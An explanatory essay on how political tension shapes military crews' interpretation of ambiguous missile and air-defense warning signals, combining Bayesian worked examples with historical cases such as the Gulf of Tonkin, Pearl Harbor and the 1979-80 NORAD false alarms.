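# How political tension changes operators' reading of ambiguous warning signals

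## What do warning crews decide, and where can politics enter?

Military crews watch for signs of attack around the clock. Some work far from any front, using satellite and radar data to look for missile launches anywhere in the world. Others work beside a launcher or in a ship's control room, looking for hostile aircraft and missiles nearby. Both interpret warning signals, which are sensor readings or system messages that may indicate an attack but may also come from a fault, glare or a friendly aircraft. Crews usually have minutes to decide which, and they know whether their country is at peace, in a crisis or at war. Political tension might make them quicker to read a signal as an attack, which might be reasonable, since an attack is more likely during a crisis than without one.

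### The missile-warning crew

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a Senate investigation of a series of false alerts, describes a design that the United States still uses in outline. Satellites detect the infrared heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and some minutes later ground radars detect the missile itself. Dual phenomenology is the practice of requiring two physically different kinds of sensor to agree. It helps because the two kinds tend to fail for different reasons. Solar glare can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. In October 1979 an old rocket body falling out of orbit looked like a submarine-launched missile to a US radar, but it had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

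In *First Warning*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on Iran's 2024 missile attacks on Israel, operators said that an alert begins with three dings, followed by a track on the screen. A crew of about half a dozen checks the trajectory and flight profile, and a second experienced operator has to confirm what the first one sees. The crew then notifies an operations center, which works out which bases and ships lie in the path. According to Air Force Times' *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021), the infrared sensors are sensitive enough for operators to tell a missile's threat class and where it is heading.

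A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, divides warning work into three roles, whose definitions Hayes (2026) quotes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Detection means picking a real event out of background noise. Discrimination means separating launches that threaten the United States or its interests from those that do not, and notification means passing the result to the command centers. Discrimination matters because real launches are common. A single US squadron reported some 2,700 in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Unit that Tracked Iranian Missiles Earns New Honor*, and Hayes counts six to 20 in an uneventful shift at the main warning base in Colorado.

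How long the crew has depends on the missile. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline for a Russian attack on the United States. A satellite detects the plume about one minute after launch. By minute four, the early-warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America, so they have roughly three minutes to decide. If their confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president between minutes four and nine. The first report rests on infrared data alone because the big radars confirm the attack only between minutes ten and fifteen, and the president may be hearing options before any radar data arrives. The first warheads land at around minute 27. Missiles from a submarine close to the coast could arrive much sooner. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear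 War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates that leaders could have anywhere from half an hour to effectively no time to decide.

Warning crews judge whether an attack is under way, while others decide whether to retaliate. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Under the 1980 procedure, duty officers at four command posts first held a "missile display conference" to look at the data. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. The president joined only at the third stage, the "missile attack conference". Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences on possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980. Four threat assessment conferences took place in that period, and nobody had ever convened a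 missile attack conference.

A mistaken reading can trigger steps short of retaliation. On June 3, 1980, when a faulty chip sent false missile counts to the bomber command's display, the duty controller ordered alert crews to their aircraft to start engines. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape, and they stressed that many further decisions lay between starting engines and flying an attack mission. They also recommended keeping the job of judging an attack separate from that of responding to one. Everyone they asked agreed, though they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally. Missile defense has a similar division. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that NORAD personnel handle missile warning but have "no voice" in deciding whether to engage the incoming missile.

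Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet warning chain, mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The satellite center reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the air defense forces, and they reported to the General Staff, though some alarms seem to have traveled up automatically. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who judged an alarm false in September 1983, worked at the lowest level of this chain. If the General Staff accepted a warning, its duty officer would contact the political leadership, whose first available step was a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. On this account, even an alarm that everybody believed would have led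 to a launch only after several further decisions.

### The air-defense crew

An air-defense crew can fire, so its errors can have more immediate consequences. Its operators see tracks, which are moving symbols with a speed, height and heading, and must sort them into friends, unknowns and hostiles. One of their tools is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back the right reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is harder to interpret because the aircraft could be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

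In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, coming directly at the battery. The computer had chosen that symbol based on features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, as procedure required. Three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the destruction of the aircraft, and the UK Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute of that time to decide whether to engage.

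Sometimes no one above the crew decides whether to fire. *JP 3-01*, a US joint doctrine publication, provides for sector, regional and area air defense commanders. But a crew that believes a missile is coming at it may fire in self-defense, a right that the U.S. Air Force describes as inherent in all rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a unit may shoot. The battery in Kuwait also had little outside help. FlightGlobal reported that vital parts of its communications equipment were still in transit, which restricted it to working on its own. The same few people identified the target and destroyed it. If politics biases a missile-warning officer's reading, other people may catch the mistake before anything irreversible happens, but a battery in this position has no one else to catch it.

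### Two errors, and two kinds of warning

Either crew can raise a false alarm by taking a harmless event for an attack, or miss an attack by taking it for a harmless event. With the same equipment, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Hart and Goldwater called balancing the two a continuing problem, because sensors had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the crews with irrelevant detections. The 2011 instruction also says that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero.

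The right balance between missed attacks and false alarms depends on how much harm each would do. Hayes shows the same command striking that balance differently for two audiences. For troops within range of short-range missiles, commanders have adopted "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. A false report may lose soldiers some sleep, but a missed attack could kill them. After Iran struck Al-Asad, an Iraqi air base, with ballistic missiles in January 2020, a US general told CBS News that if the warning officer had not done her job, "today we would be talking about dead Americans." For warning of a nuclear attack on the United States, where a false alarm could help start a nuclear war, the instruction leaves little room for error and requires unambiguous information. Hayes doubts that such information is normally available.

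A decision threshold is the probability of attack above which a crew reports, warns or fires. One crew can have different thresholds for different actions. The threshold applies to the posterior probability, which is how likely an attack is once the crew has taken the signal into account. That probability depends on the prior probability, which is how likely an attack was before the signal arrived, and on how much better the signal fits an attack than a harmless cause.

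Much of what a crew knows about the prior comes from strategic warning, the intelligence and political signs that an attack may be coming. Tactical warning is the sensor evidence that one is under way. Strategic warning can arrive days ahead without giving the hour of the attack. In April 2024 the American crews knew that Iran had promised to retaliate against Israel, but not when it would. An officer says in the BBC's *Sparring in space* that her unit had advance warning, which most launches do not come with, before Iran fired on the al-Udeid base in Qatar in 2025. Neither kind of warning replaces the other. A threat from a foreign government makes a missile less surprising, but it cannot show that the track on the screen is one.

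### Five routes from tension to decision

The most straightforward effect of tension is to change the prior probability of an attack. If an attack really is more likely this week than last, crews should give an identical signal more credence this week, by an amount that can be calculated. When an attack is less likely, they should give the signal less credence. Podvig argues that Soviet personnel expected nuclear war to come only after a long crisis or a conventional war, and that this expectation allowed them to dismiss alarms as malfunctions.

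Tension can also change a crew's threshold for acting without changing its belief about whether an attack is under way, because it changes how much harm a mistake would do. A missed attack does more harm when troops have massed within range of the enemy's missiles. But a crisis can make a false alarm more harmful too, so it doesn't always push crews toward firing. Friendly aircraft may fill the sky over a battery, and an adversary who sees bombers start their engines may think an attack is coming.

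In expectation bias, by contrast, the crew's expectation alters what it perceives or reports beyond what the evidence warrants. An operator who expects an attack may see a level track as a diving one, or may report high confidence when the data support only medium. US Navy investigators used the term "scenario fulfillment" for something similar after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Reporting can go wrong even when the operator perceives the signal correctly. For example, the political situation is counted twice if an operator raises the stated confidence because of it and a commander, believing the report reflects only sensor data, raises it again for the same reason.

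This distortion of perception or reporting is the only one of the five routes that is strictly a bias. A crew that overrates the current danger or the harm a miss would do will also make errors, but it has misjudged its situation and may still have read the signal correctly.

Rules for reporting a warning can be relaxed in a crisis, and an operator who follows the relaxed rules exactly may raise more false alarms without being biased. The 2011 instruction requires theater warning crews in peacetime to take two separate actions, such as pressing a release button twice, before a missile report goes out. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The second action mainly guards against slips of the hand, so dropping it is a small change. Barrett and colleagues assumed a much larger change in their model of accidental nuclear war. In the model, both the United States and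 Russia would want satellites and radar to agree before considering a launch in calm times, but would accept a warning from either one in a crisis. This is an assumption about how leaders would use warning, and they acknowledge uncertainty and debate about actual practice.

A crisis can also change the signals themselves. In the days between the American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and Iran's missile strike of January 2020, US operators arranged their infrared sensors for the best coverage of the region, Air Force Times reported. That was sensible, but a wider or closer search also picks up more harmless events, and moving a sensor can itself produce unusual readings. Hart and Goldwater noted that crews routinely held conferences when a change in a sensor's position or configuration might have this effect. Military activity also adds real but harmless launches. One of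 the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 followed a Soviet training exercise in which one of four submarine missiles appeared to threaten an unusual area. Jamming can block a friendly aircraft's IFF reply, which makes the aircraft look just like one that has not answered. In such conditions, a crew could make more mistakes without any change in its habits, because its evidence is worse.

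These routes are hard to separate in an accident report, and the Tornado case shows signs of nearly all of them. FlightGlobal reported that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. That could have given the crew good reason to think the danger was higher, or it could have primed them to see another missile. The apparent missile was heading for the crew, so they might have died if it was real and they held fire. The British inquiry found the rules for engaging anti-radiation missiles too weak to protect friendly aircraft, and the computer's criteria for recognizing such missiles too broad for the known Iraqi threat. It also noted that Patriot crews learn to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the Tornado would probably have been reclassified if this crew had waited. The aircraft's IFF had failed. Caplin (2004), the British minister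 who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. That verdict fits an honest inference from bad data and a distorted inference equally well. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how likely the crew thought an attack was before the track appeared, and what the same people would have done with the same track on a quiet day.

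## How much should a crisis change belief in the same alarm?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, answers this exactly for anyone who can put numbers on the problem. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this form the theorem is a single multiplication:

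posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if there is an attack than if there is none. Political tension normally changes the prior odds, while the quality of the sensor affects the likelihood ratio.

### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a sensor sounds an alarm in 90% of attacks and in 1 of every 10,000 hours without an attack, which is about one false alarm every 14 months. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.0001, or 9,000.

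Suppose the prior probability of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million in calm times, or a little under 0.1% a year. After an alarm, the odds of an attack are about 0.0009, or a posterior probability of about 0.09%. Now suppose the prior rises to 1 in 10,000 per hour in a crisis, or roughly 3% over two weeks. After the same alarm, the odds are about 0.9, or a posterior probability of about 47%.

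Ten million calm hours would contain, on average, one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. Ten million crisis hours would contain 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 900, and about 1,000 false alarms, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. A crew that dismisses an alarm in a quiet month and takes an identical one very seriously in a crisis may therefore be reasoning correctly both times. If the crew took every crisis alarm for an attack, it would be wrong slightly more than half the time, so a mistake alone does not show that a crew was biased.

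The table adds three variations on the example.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Posterior in calm | Posterior in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9,000 | 0.09% | 47% |
| Two independent sensors | 900,000 | 8% | 99% |
| Two sensors that share a fault | 18,000 | 0.2% | 64% |
| One alarm, with ten times as many false alarms | 900 | – | 8% |

In the second row, another sensor with a likelihood ratio of 100 also reports an attack. If the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons, their ratios multiply. An attack is then almost certain in a crisis but still unlikely in calm times, when both sensors would give false alarms together about eleven times as often as they would both detect a real attack.

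The multiplication is valid only if the sensors are independent. Suppose that whatever caused a false alarm in the first sensor would probably cause one in the second, so the second report has a ratio of only 2. The crisis figure is then 64%, but a crew that wrongly assumed the sensors were independent would put it at 99%. In the extreme case, one faulty chip feeds both displays, and the second display adds no evidence.

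The last row covers a crisis that also makes the evidence worse, for example through jamming or military exercises. If false alarms become ten times as frequent, each alarm is only a tenth as strong as evidence, and the posterior falls from 47% to about 8%. That is still far above the calm figure, but a crew that raised its prior without lowering its trust in the sensor would badly overestimate the danger.

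The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes a roughly tenfold rise in false alarms at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium. The rise came after the site combined a new alarm system with its old one to save money. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three layers of alarmed fencing and reached the storage building. The report attributes the breach to a breakdown of security culture. But the guards also had a sound reason to give each alarm less weight, which made a real intrusion easier to miss.

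Political tension matters most for alarms of moderate strength, which are the only ones where it can determine whether an attack is likely. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability of an attack would be only about 0.1% even at the crisis prior, while with a ratio of 10 billion, an attack would be nearly certain even at the calm prior.

### When to report and when to fire

How likely an attack is does not settle what a crew should do about it. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for picking signals out of noise, supplies a rule. The rule weights the cost of each kind of error by its probability and counts correct decisions as free. On that basis, it is better to act when

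posterior odds > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is three times as bad, it is 25%.

Standley, Nuño and Sharpe apply an equivalent rule to attack warning in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*. They use the prior and how harmful each kind of error would be to calculate a "critical" likelihood ratio, which the evidence has to exceed. In the example above, if both errors are equally harmful, the critical ratio is about 10 million in calm times and about 10,000 in a crisis. The single alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9,000, which is far below the first threshold and just below the second. An organization can work out the critical ratio before any alarm sounds, when it has time to argue about the assumptions.

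The probability of attack that justifies acting depends on the action, because the harm from a mistake does too. A false report to a higher command may wake some officers and interrupt their work, while a failure to report could deprive the country of its only chance to respond in time. If the second error is 10,000 times as bad as the first, the crew should report any alarm with a probability above about 0.01%. Even the single calm-time alarm, at 0.09%, exceeds that threshold. For a nuclear launch, acting by mistake is the worse error. A launch on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, while a country that waits may still be able to retaliate with its surviving forces. If the mistaken launch is 100 times as bad as the delay, the threshold is about 99%. Two independent sensors in a crisis give odds of 90 to 1, or about 98.9%, which is just below it.

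An operator can be right to report an alarm even if nobody higher in the chain of command should act on it. But the report should not overstate the evidence. If an operator claims high confidence because missing a real threat would be terrible, the severity of a miss is counted twice, because the commander who receives the report will also take it into account.

A government can also shift the balance in advance through its launch policy. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American options, ranging from launching only after warheads had landed to launching on warning. They proposed a way to calculate, for each option, the probability of an accidental nuclear strike and the probability that the United States would be unable to respond to an attack. Waiting for impact lowers the first probability but raises the second. The size of the increase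 depends on how many weapons and communication links would survive, and Paté-Cornell and Neu described their own analysis of survival as very crude.

### Warning now or waiting

The threshold rule assumes that someone has to decide immediately. An intelligence analyst who sees signs of a coming attack can often wait for better evidence, at the risk of warning too late. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models this choice and applies the model to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

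Every half-day, the analyst in the model updates her probabilities with the latest signals, projects how the crisis might develop, and compares the expected loss from an alert now with that from an alert later. If several sources share a weakness, she treats them as one source, so that one fault isn't counted as two confirmations. Every alert causes a fixed loss, such as missed training. An attack does far more damage if it comes before the forces have had time to respond to a warning, and Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that those on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, needed two days. The model also gives later losses less weight than immediate ones, so the analyst has a reason to wait until a warning would barely arrive in time.

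Most of the evidence in this case was radio silence. On November 26, an American listening station reported that the Japanese carriers were in home waters. After that, no one intercepted a signal they could attribute to the carriers, and US naval intelligence concluded that they were still in port. Blum and Paté-Cornell used American documents of the time to estimate the probability of silence for each place the carriers might be: 80% for home waters and the open ocean, 50% for the areas around likely targets, and 20% for the Chinese coast and the Japanese-held islands, where American analysts expected heavy radio traffic. On these figures, silence was evidence against a fleet near China or the islands. But it was equally probable whether the fleet was in port or crossing the open Pacific, so anyone who inferred from it that the carriers were at home was relying on a prior belief.

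On the same reconstruction, American planners should have given a 9.5% probability to Oahu as the carriers' next target at the end of November, and 85.5% to Manila Bay in the Philippines. The estimates changed slowly as the silence continued. By December 6, the probability of an attack on Oahu within the next seven days was still only 2.5%. Yet the model produced an alert for Oahu on December 2, when the probability of an attack there was too small to show up on Blum and Paté-Cornell's graph, because they had treated an unwarned strike as 100,000 times as bad as an alert. With that ratio, a probability of 0.001% would be enough to justify an alert under the simple threshold rule.

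The result therefore depends heavily on how an alert is valued relative to an unwarned attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell searched the archives for any contemporary discussion of this and found none. They present their figures as illustrative and based only on their own sense of history, and they chose them knowing the outcome. A single famous surprise attack also can't show how often the same rule would have sent the fleet to sea unnecessarily.

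The model would need changes before a missile-warning crew could use it. It assumes that an attack will come sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never false. That was a fair assumption about Japan in late 1941, but a missile crew has to allow for the possibility that no attack is coming. The Pearl Harbor example also required about 14,000 probability estimates, although simple rules generated many of them. A crew with three minutes could benefit from such a calculation only if other people had done most of it beforehand.

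### Expectation as inference and as bias

Leaders in a crisis may be "more psychologically or strategically predisposed" to launch on apparently credible signs of attack, according to the research organization RAND. A strategic predisposition could simply reflect the threshold rule, and although a psychological one sounds like bias, the political scientist Robert Jervis warned against diagnosing bias too quickly.

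In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that people tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident in their beliefs. He denied that this is necessarily irrational. Someone who has good grounds for thinking a foreign government aggressive should be suspicious of what it does, and nobody could hold a stable view if they revised it for every observation that did not fit. Bayes' theorem supports him, since a person with a well-founded prior should need strong evidence to abandon it and should interpret weak evidence largely in light of it.

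Jervis noted that a golf ball close by, a baseball farther off and a basketball farther still can produce the same image on the retina of an observer using one eye. Without another clue, an observer who names the wrong ball is mistaken but has not distorted anything. Some sensor readings are ambiguous in the same way, and operators can then favor one explanation over another only on the basis of their prior beliefs.

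Being right does not show that someone reasoned well. Winston Churchill recognized the threat from Nazi Germany early, while Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease Hitler, did not. According to Jervis, both men reasoned in basically the same way, fitting each new German action into what they already believed. Likewise, a warning officer who correctly dismisses an alarm may have reasoned no better than one who believes it.

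Jervis still thought that people get the balance wrong, and proposed that they more often cling to an established view for too long than give it up too soon. He was writing about how governments judge each other's intentions, where he found perception and judgment almost impossible to separate. They are easier to separate in a warning crew, because instruments often record what they detected and an investigator can compare the recording with what the crew reported.

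One sign of bias is double counting, as when an operator and a commander both adjust for the same intelligence. In the worked example, the operator's figure of 47% already includes the thousandfold rise in the prior. If the commander multiplies the odds by a thousand again, the probability rises to 99.9%. The operator could prevent this error by reporting only the strength of the sensor evidence.

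One person can also count the same evidence twice. Jervis pointed out that many events give a belief less independent support than they seem to, because the belief shaped how people interpreted them. If an analyst reads an ambiguous troop movement as hostile only because there is a crisis, the movement is not further evidence that the crisis is dangerous.

Altering the observation is a different fault. In 1795, the French astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved relative to its neighbors, which he knew to be unreasonable. He crossed out his first observation, put a question mark beside the second and did not pursue the matter. If he had, he might have discovered Neptune. Jervis was inclined to forgive him, since a scientist who chased every anomaly would never finish anything. Lalande may have had good reason to suspect a mistake, but anyone relying on a record without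 the first observation would have been less likely to discover that he hadn't made one.

By the same standard, an operator who expects a fault may report that a track is descending and add that it is probably spurious, but should not report it as level. An investigator could check the original crew's report by showing the recording to other operators who know nothing of the political situation. They might disagree with the crew about what the track was, but they should give the same height, speed and heading. A crisis can legitimately change how far a crew trusts a reading, as it does when jamming makes false alarms more common. The crew should then be able to point to something about the equipment or its surroundings that justifies the change.

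Ignoring evidence against an attack is also a bias. Suppose that the second sensor in the example detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.9% of comparable hours, which would give a likelihood ratio of 100. If it detects nothing by the time it should have seen a missile, the likelihood ratio of that silence is about 0.1, and the crisis posterior falls from 47% to about 8%. A crew that would have treated a radar detection as confirmation has to count the absence of one as evidence against the attack, unless the radar could not yet have seen the missile, in which case its silence is not evidence either way.

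Jervis advised deciding beforehand what would count for and against a belief, since an awkward fact is easy to explain away after it has appeared. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov treated the small number of missiles reported as evidence against an attack, because five seemed too few for a real one. Jervis also recommended giving somebody the job of arguing for the unpopular interpretation. He suggested that the American government might have been less surprised in 1941 if one official had been assigned to argue that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. The people who write a crew's procedures could hold such a debate in advance, since the crew could not hold it in three minutes.

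### If nobody knows the prior

The main objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the prior probability of a nuclear attack. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so there are no cases to count. The National Academies concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and that analysts often have only expert opinion.

Strategic warning rarely comes in a usable form either. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, observed that intelligence analysts hedge their conclusions with phrases like "very likely" and "better than even chance". Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, treated warning as assigning probabilities to specific hypotheses, such as whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's young nuclear forces within a month of August 1969. A crew would still have to convert a monthly probability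 to the time unit of its sensor's false-alarm rate. The example's crisis prior of 1 in 10,000 per hour corresponds to about 7% over a month.

An estimate based on historical frequencies depends on which history is considered relevant. Standley and colleagues used wars between states since 1816 to estimate that NATO has an 8.8% chance of being attacked in any given year. They acknowledged that this part of their work was simplistic. The data include wars fought long before NATO or nuclear weapons existed, so the figure has little bearing on how likely a missile attack is on a particular night.

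Uncertainty about the prior can make the answer useless. If the crisis prior might be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per hour, the posterior after one alarm lies anywhere from 8% to 90%. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) defined probability as a degree of belief, which allows a prior without a record of past attacks, but they warned that the figures may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. They therefore distinguished uncertainty about whether an attack is under way from uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and asked how much the second kind should matter to a prudent decision-maker when the stakes include an accidental nuclear attack.

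In standard decision theory, someone making a single choice should average over the possible priors. If 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million seem equally plausible, the average is about 1 in 20,000, and the posterior after one alarm is about 31%. The higher guess dominates the average, so a few alarmed experts can raise it substantially. Averaging also hides how uncertain the number is, which a leader considering an irreversible step would want to know.

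If crews discount alarms in quiet periods and an adversary knows it, a quiet period becomes a better time to attack. The National Academies list adaptive adversaries among the reasons ordinary risk methods fit this subject poorly. A long peace is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a long accident-free run would be for a machine.

Some conclusions don't require a precise prior. Whatever the calm prior is, a crisis that multiplies the odds of an attack by a thousand also multiplies the posterior odds by a thousand, provided the sensors behave as before. The National Academies likewise see value in comparing risks with each other, and in setting extreme bounds on a probability and then narrowing them. A crew can use such bounds by first calculating the prior above which the single alarm is more likely true than false, about 1 in 9,000 per hour. An officer in a quiet year doesn't need to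 know whether the true figure is 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, because both are far below that threshold. In a severe crisis, the officer may not be able to say whether the prior is above or below it, and should report that doubt.

The likelihood ratio is easier to estimate than the prior. Test launches show how a real missile registers on a sensor, and false alarms are common enough to count. Engineers can also examine whether two sensors share a fault. But the false-alarm rate has to come from comparable conditions. In the example, a crew that used its peacetime rate in a crisis would overstate the odds of an attack by a factor of ten, even if its prior was correct.

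## Does history show alarms dismissed in calm and believed in crisis?

If political tension sways warning crews, whether reasonably or excessively, they should have dismissed alarms in calm years that they would have believed in a crisis. Nobody can rerun an alarm in a different year, so the only available test is to compare separate incidents. For each incident, it matters how tense relations were, what the signal looked like, how the crew first read it, whether anyone gave the political situation as a reason, and what settled the question. If a crew rejected an alarm because its satellites detected nothing, the incident provides little evidence about the influence of politics.

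### Two alarms believed in a crisis

On the morning of October 28, 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they took the combination for a real missile. They found the cause after 9:02 passed without an explosion. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes the incident in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

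The Moorestown crew believed the alarm in a crisis, as the claim predicts, but the crisis had also worsened their evidence. America's main warning radars faced north, so the Air Force had hurriedly turned the Moorestown radar, which normally tracked objects in space, toward Cuba. The office that usually told the crew when satellites would pass had taken on other work, and no other radar was positioned to check Moorestown's report in time. In a quiet month, the radar would not have been scanning Cuba for missiles and the crew would have had no reason to run a simulated Cuban attack, so there is no equivalent signal from a calm period to compare with this one.

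The reports from the Gulf of Tonkin on August 4, 1964, fit the claim better. Two days earlier, North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked the American destroyer Maddox. The Maddox was now back in the gulf with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, and an American listening post had warned of another North Vietnamese operation. That night radar contacts appeared and vanished, and the Maddox's sonar operators reported more than 20 torpedoes, an implausible number for boats that carried two each. The ships fired hundreds of shells. Within hours John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, cabled that "freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonarmen may have accounted for many reports."

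Robert Hanyok, a National Security Agency historian, concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which the agency declassified in 2005, that no attack took place that night. The intercepted message behind the warning was about salvaging boats damaged on August 2. The "torpedoes" were probably noise from the Maddox's own rudder and propellers as it turned sharply.

The crews had good reason to suspect an attack. The same enemy had attacked in the same waters two days before, and intelligence had told them to expect it again, so the prior probability was higher. But they also seem to have given too little weight to evidence against an attack. The Turner Joy's sonar detected no torpedoes, and a pilot overhead saw no boats. Hanyok found a further distortion in the agency's reporting, separate from the operators' reading of radar and sonar. Staff there passed on the intercepts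 that supported an attack and held back most of those that did not. He attributed this to a wish to support the Navy's claim and found no conspiracy at all levels.

### A real attack explained away

At Pearl Harbor, an officer dismissed a real signal at a time of high tension. Washington had sent its commanders in Hawaii a war warning on November 27, 1941. Just after 7 a.m. on December 7, two Army privates at the Opana radar on northern Oahu saw an unusually large echo more than 130 miles out. They telephoned the information center, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler was working only his second shift. Tyler knew that American bombers were due from California. He had also heard a Honolulu radio station playing through the night, which a friend had told him was a sign that bombers were using it to navigate. He told the privates not to worry, and the first bombs fell less than an hour later.

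Tyler's reasoning was understandable. Friendly bombers really were approaching from roughly the same direction, so a harmless explanation was likely even before he heard the report. The size of the echo might have changed his mind, since there were about a dozen bombers and more than 180 aircraft in the first Japanese wave. But the private on the telephone did not tell Tyler how many aircraft he thought he was seeing.

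This counts against the simple version of the claim, that tense periods make crews believe alarms. It also shows that the date of an alarm can be a poor measure of how tense its operators were. The Army in Hawaii had responded to the war warning mainly by guarding against sabotage, and Blum and Paté-Cornell's reconstruction suggests that American planners thought the Philippines a far likelier target. A historian who classes the week as a crisis is describing the mood in Washington, while Tyler was expecting a flight of American bombers.

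### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

The best available comparison is among alarms at NORAD alone, over nine months. Some occurred before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979, and others after the invasion, when relations had sharply declined. The contrast is imperfect because relations were already poor before the invasion. Tensions had been growing over the previous year, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary.

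The decaying rocket body set off the first alarm on October 3, 1979. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was listening to the conference call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. He wrote that, under the rules, the duty officer should have called a wider conference that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, and that the officers had considered it. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

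On November 9, 1979, test software simulating a massive Soviet attack got into NORAD's live displays. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. The operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious and began the procedures for a mass raid. Within about a minute, officers there and at two other command posts noticed contradictions. The satellites were working normally and detected no launches, and the radars detected no submarine missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. Brown wrote that the officers conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts it at eight. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him aboard.

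NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start. Neither they nor Brown gave the political situation as a reason. The evidence against an attack was so strong that political expectations could have made little difference.

The National Security Archive quotes a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had served on Carter's national security staff. Brzezinski was at home in bed, with no sensors to look at, when Odom telephoned at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. This may be the clearest case of belief in the series, but it is uncertain which alarm it belongs to. The National Security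 Archive assigns it to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980. The invasion of Afghanistan came between those dates, so it is also uncertain whether Brzezinski believed the alarm before or after the invasion.

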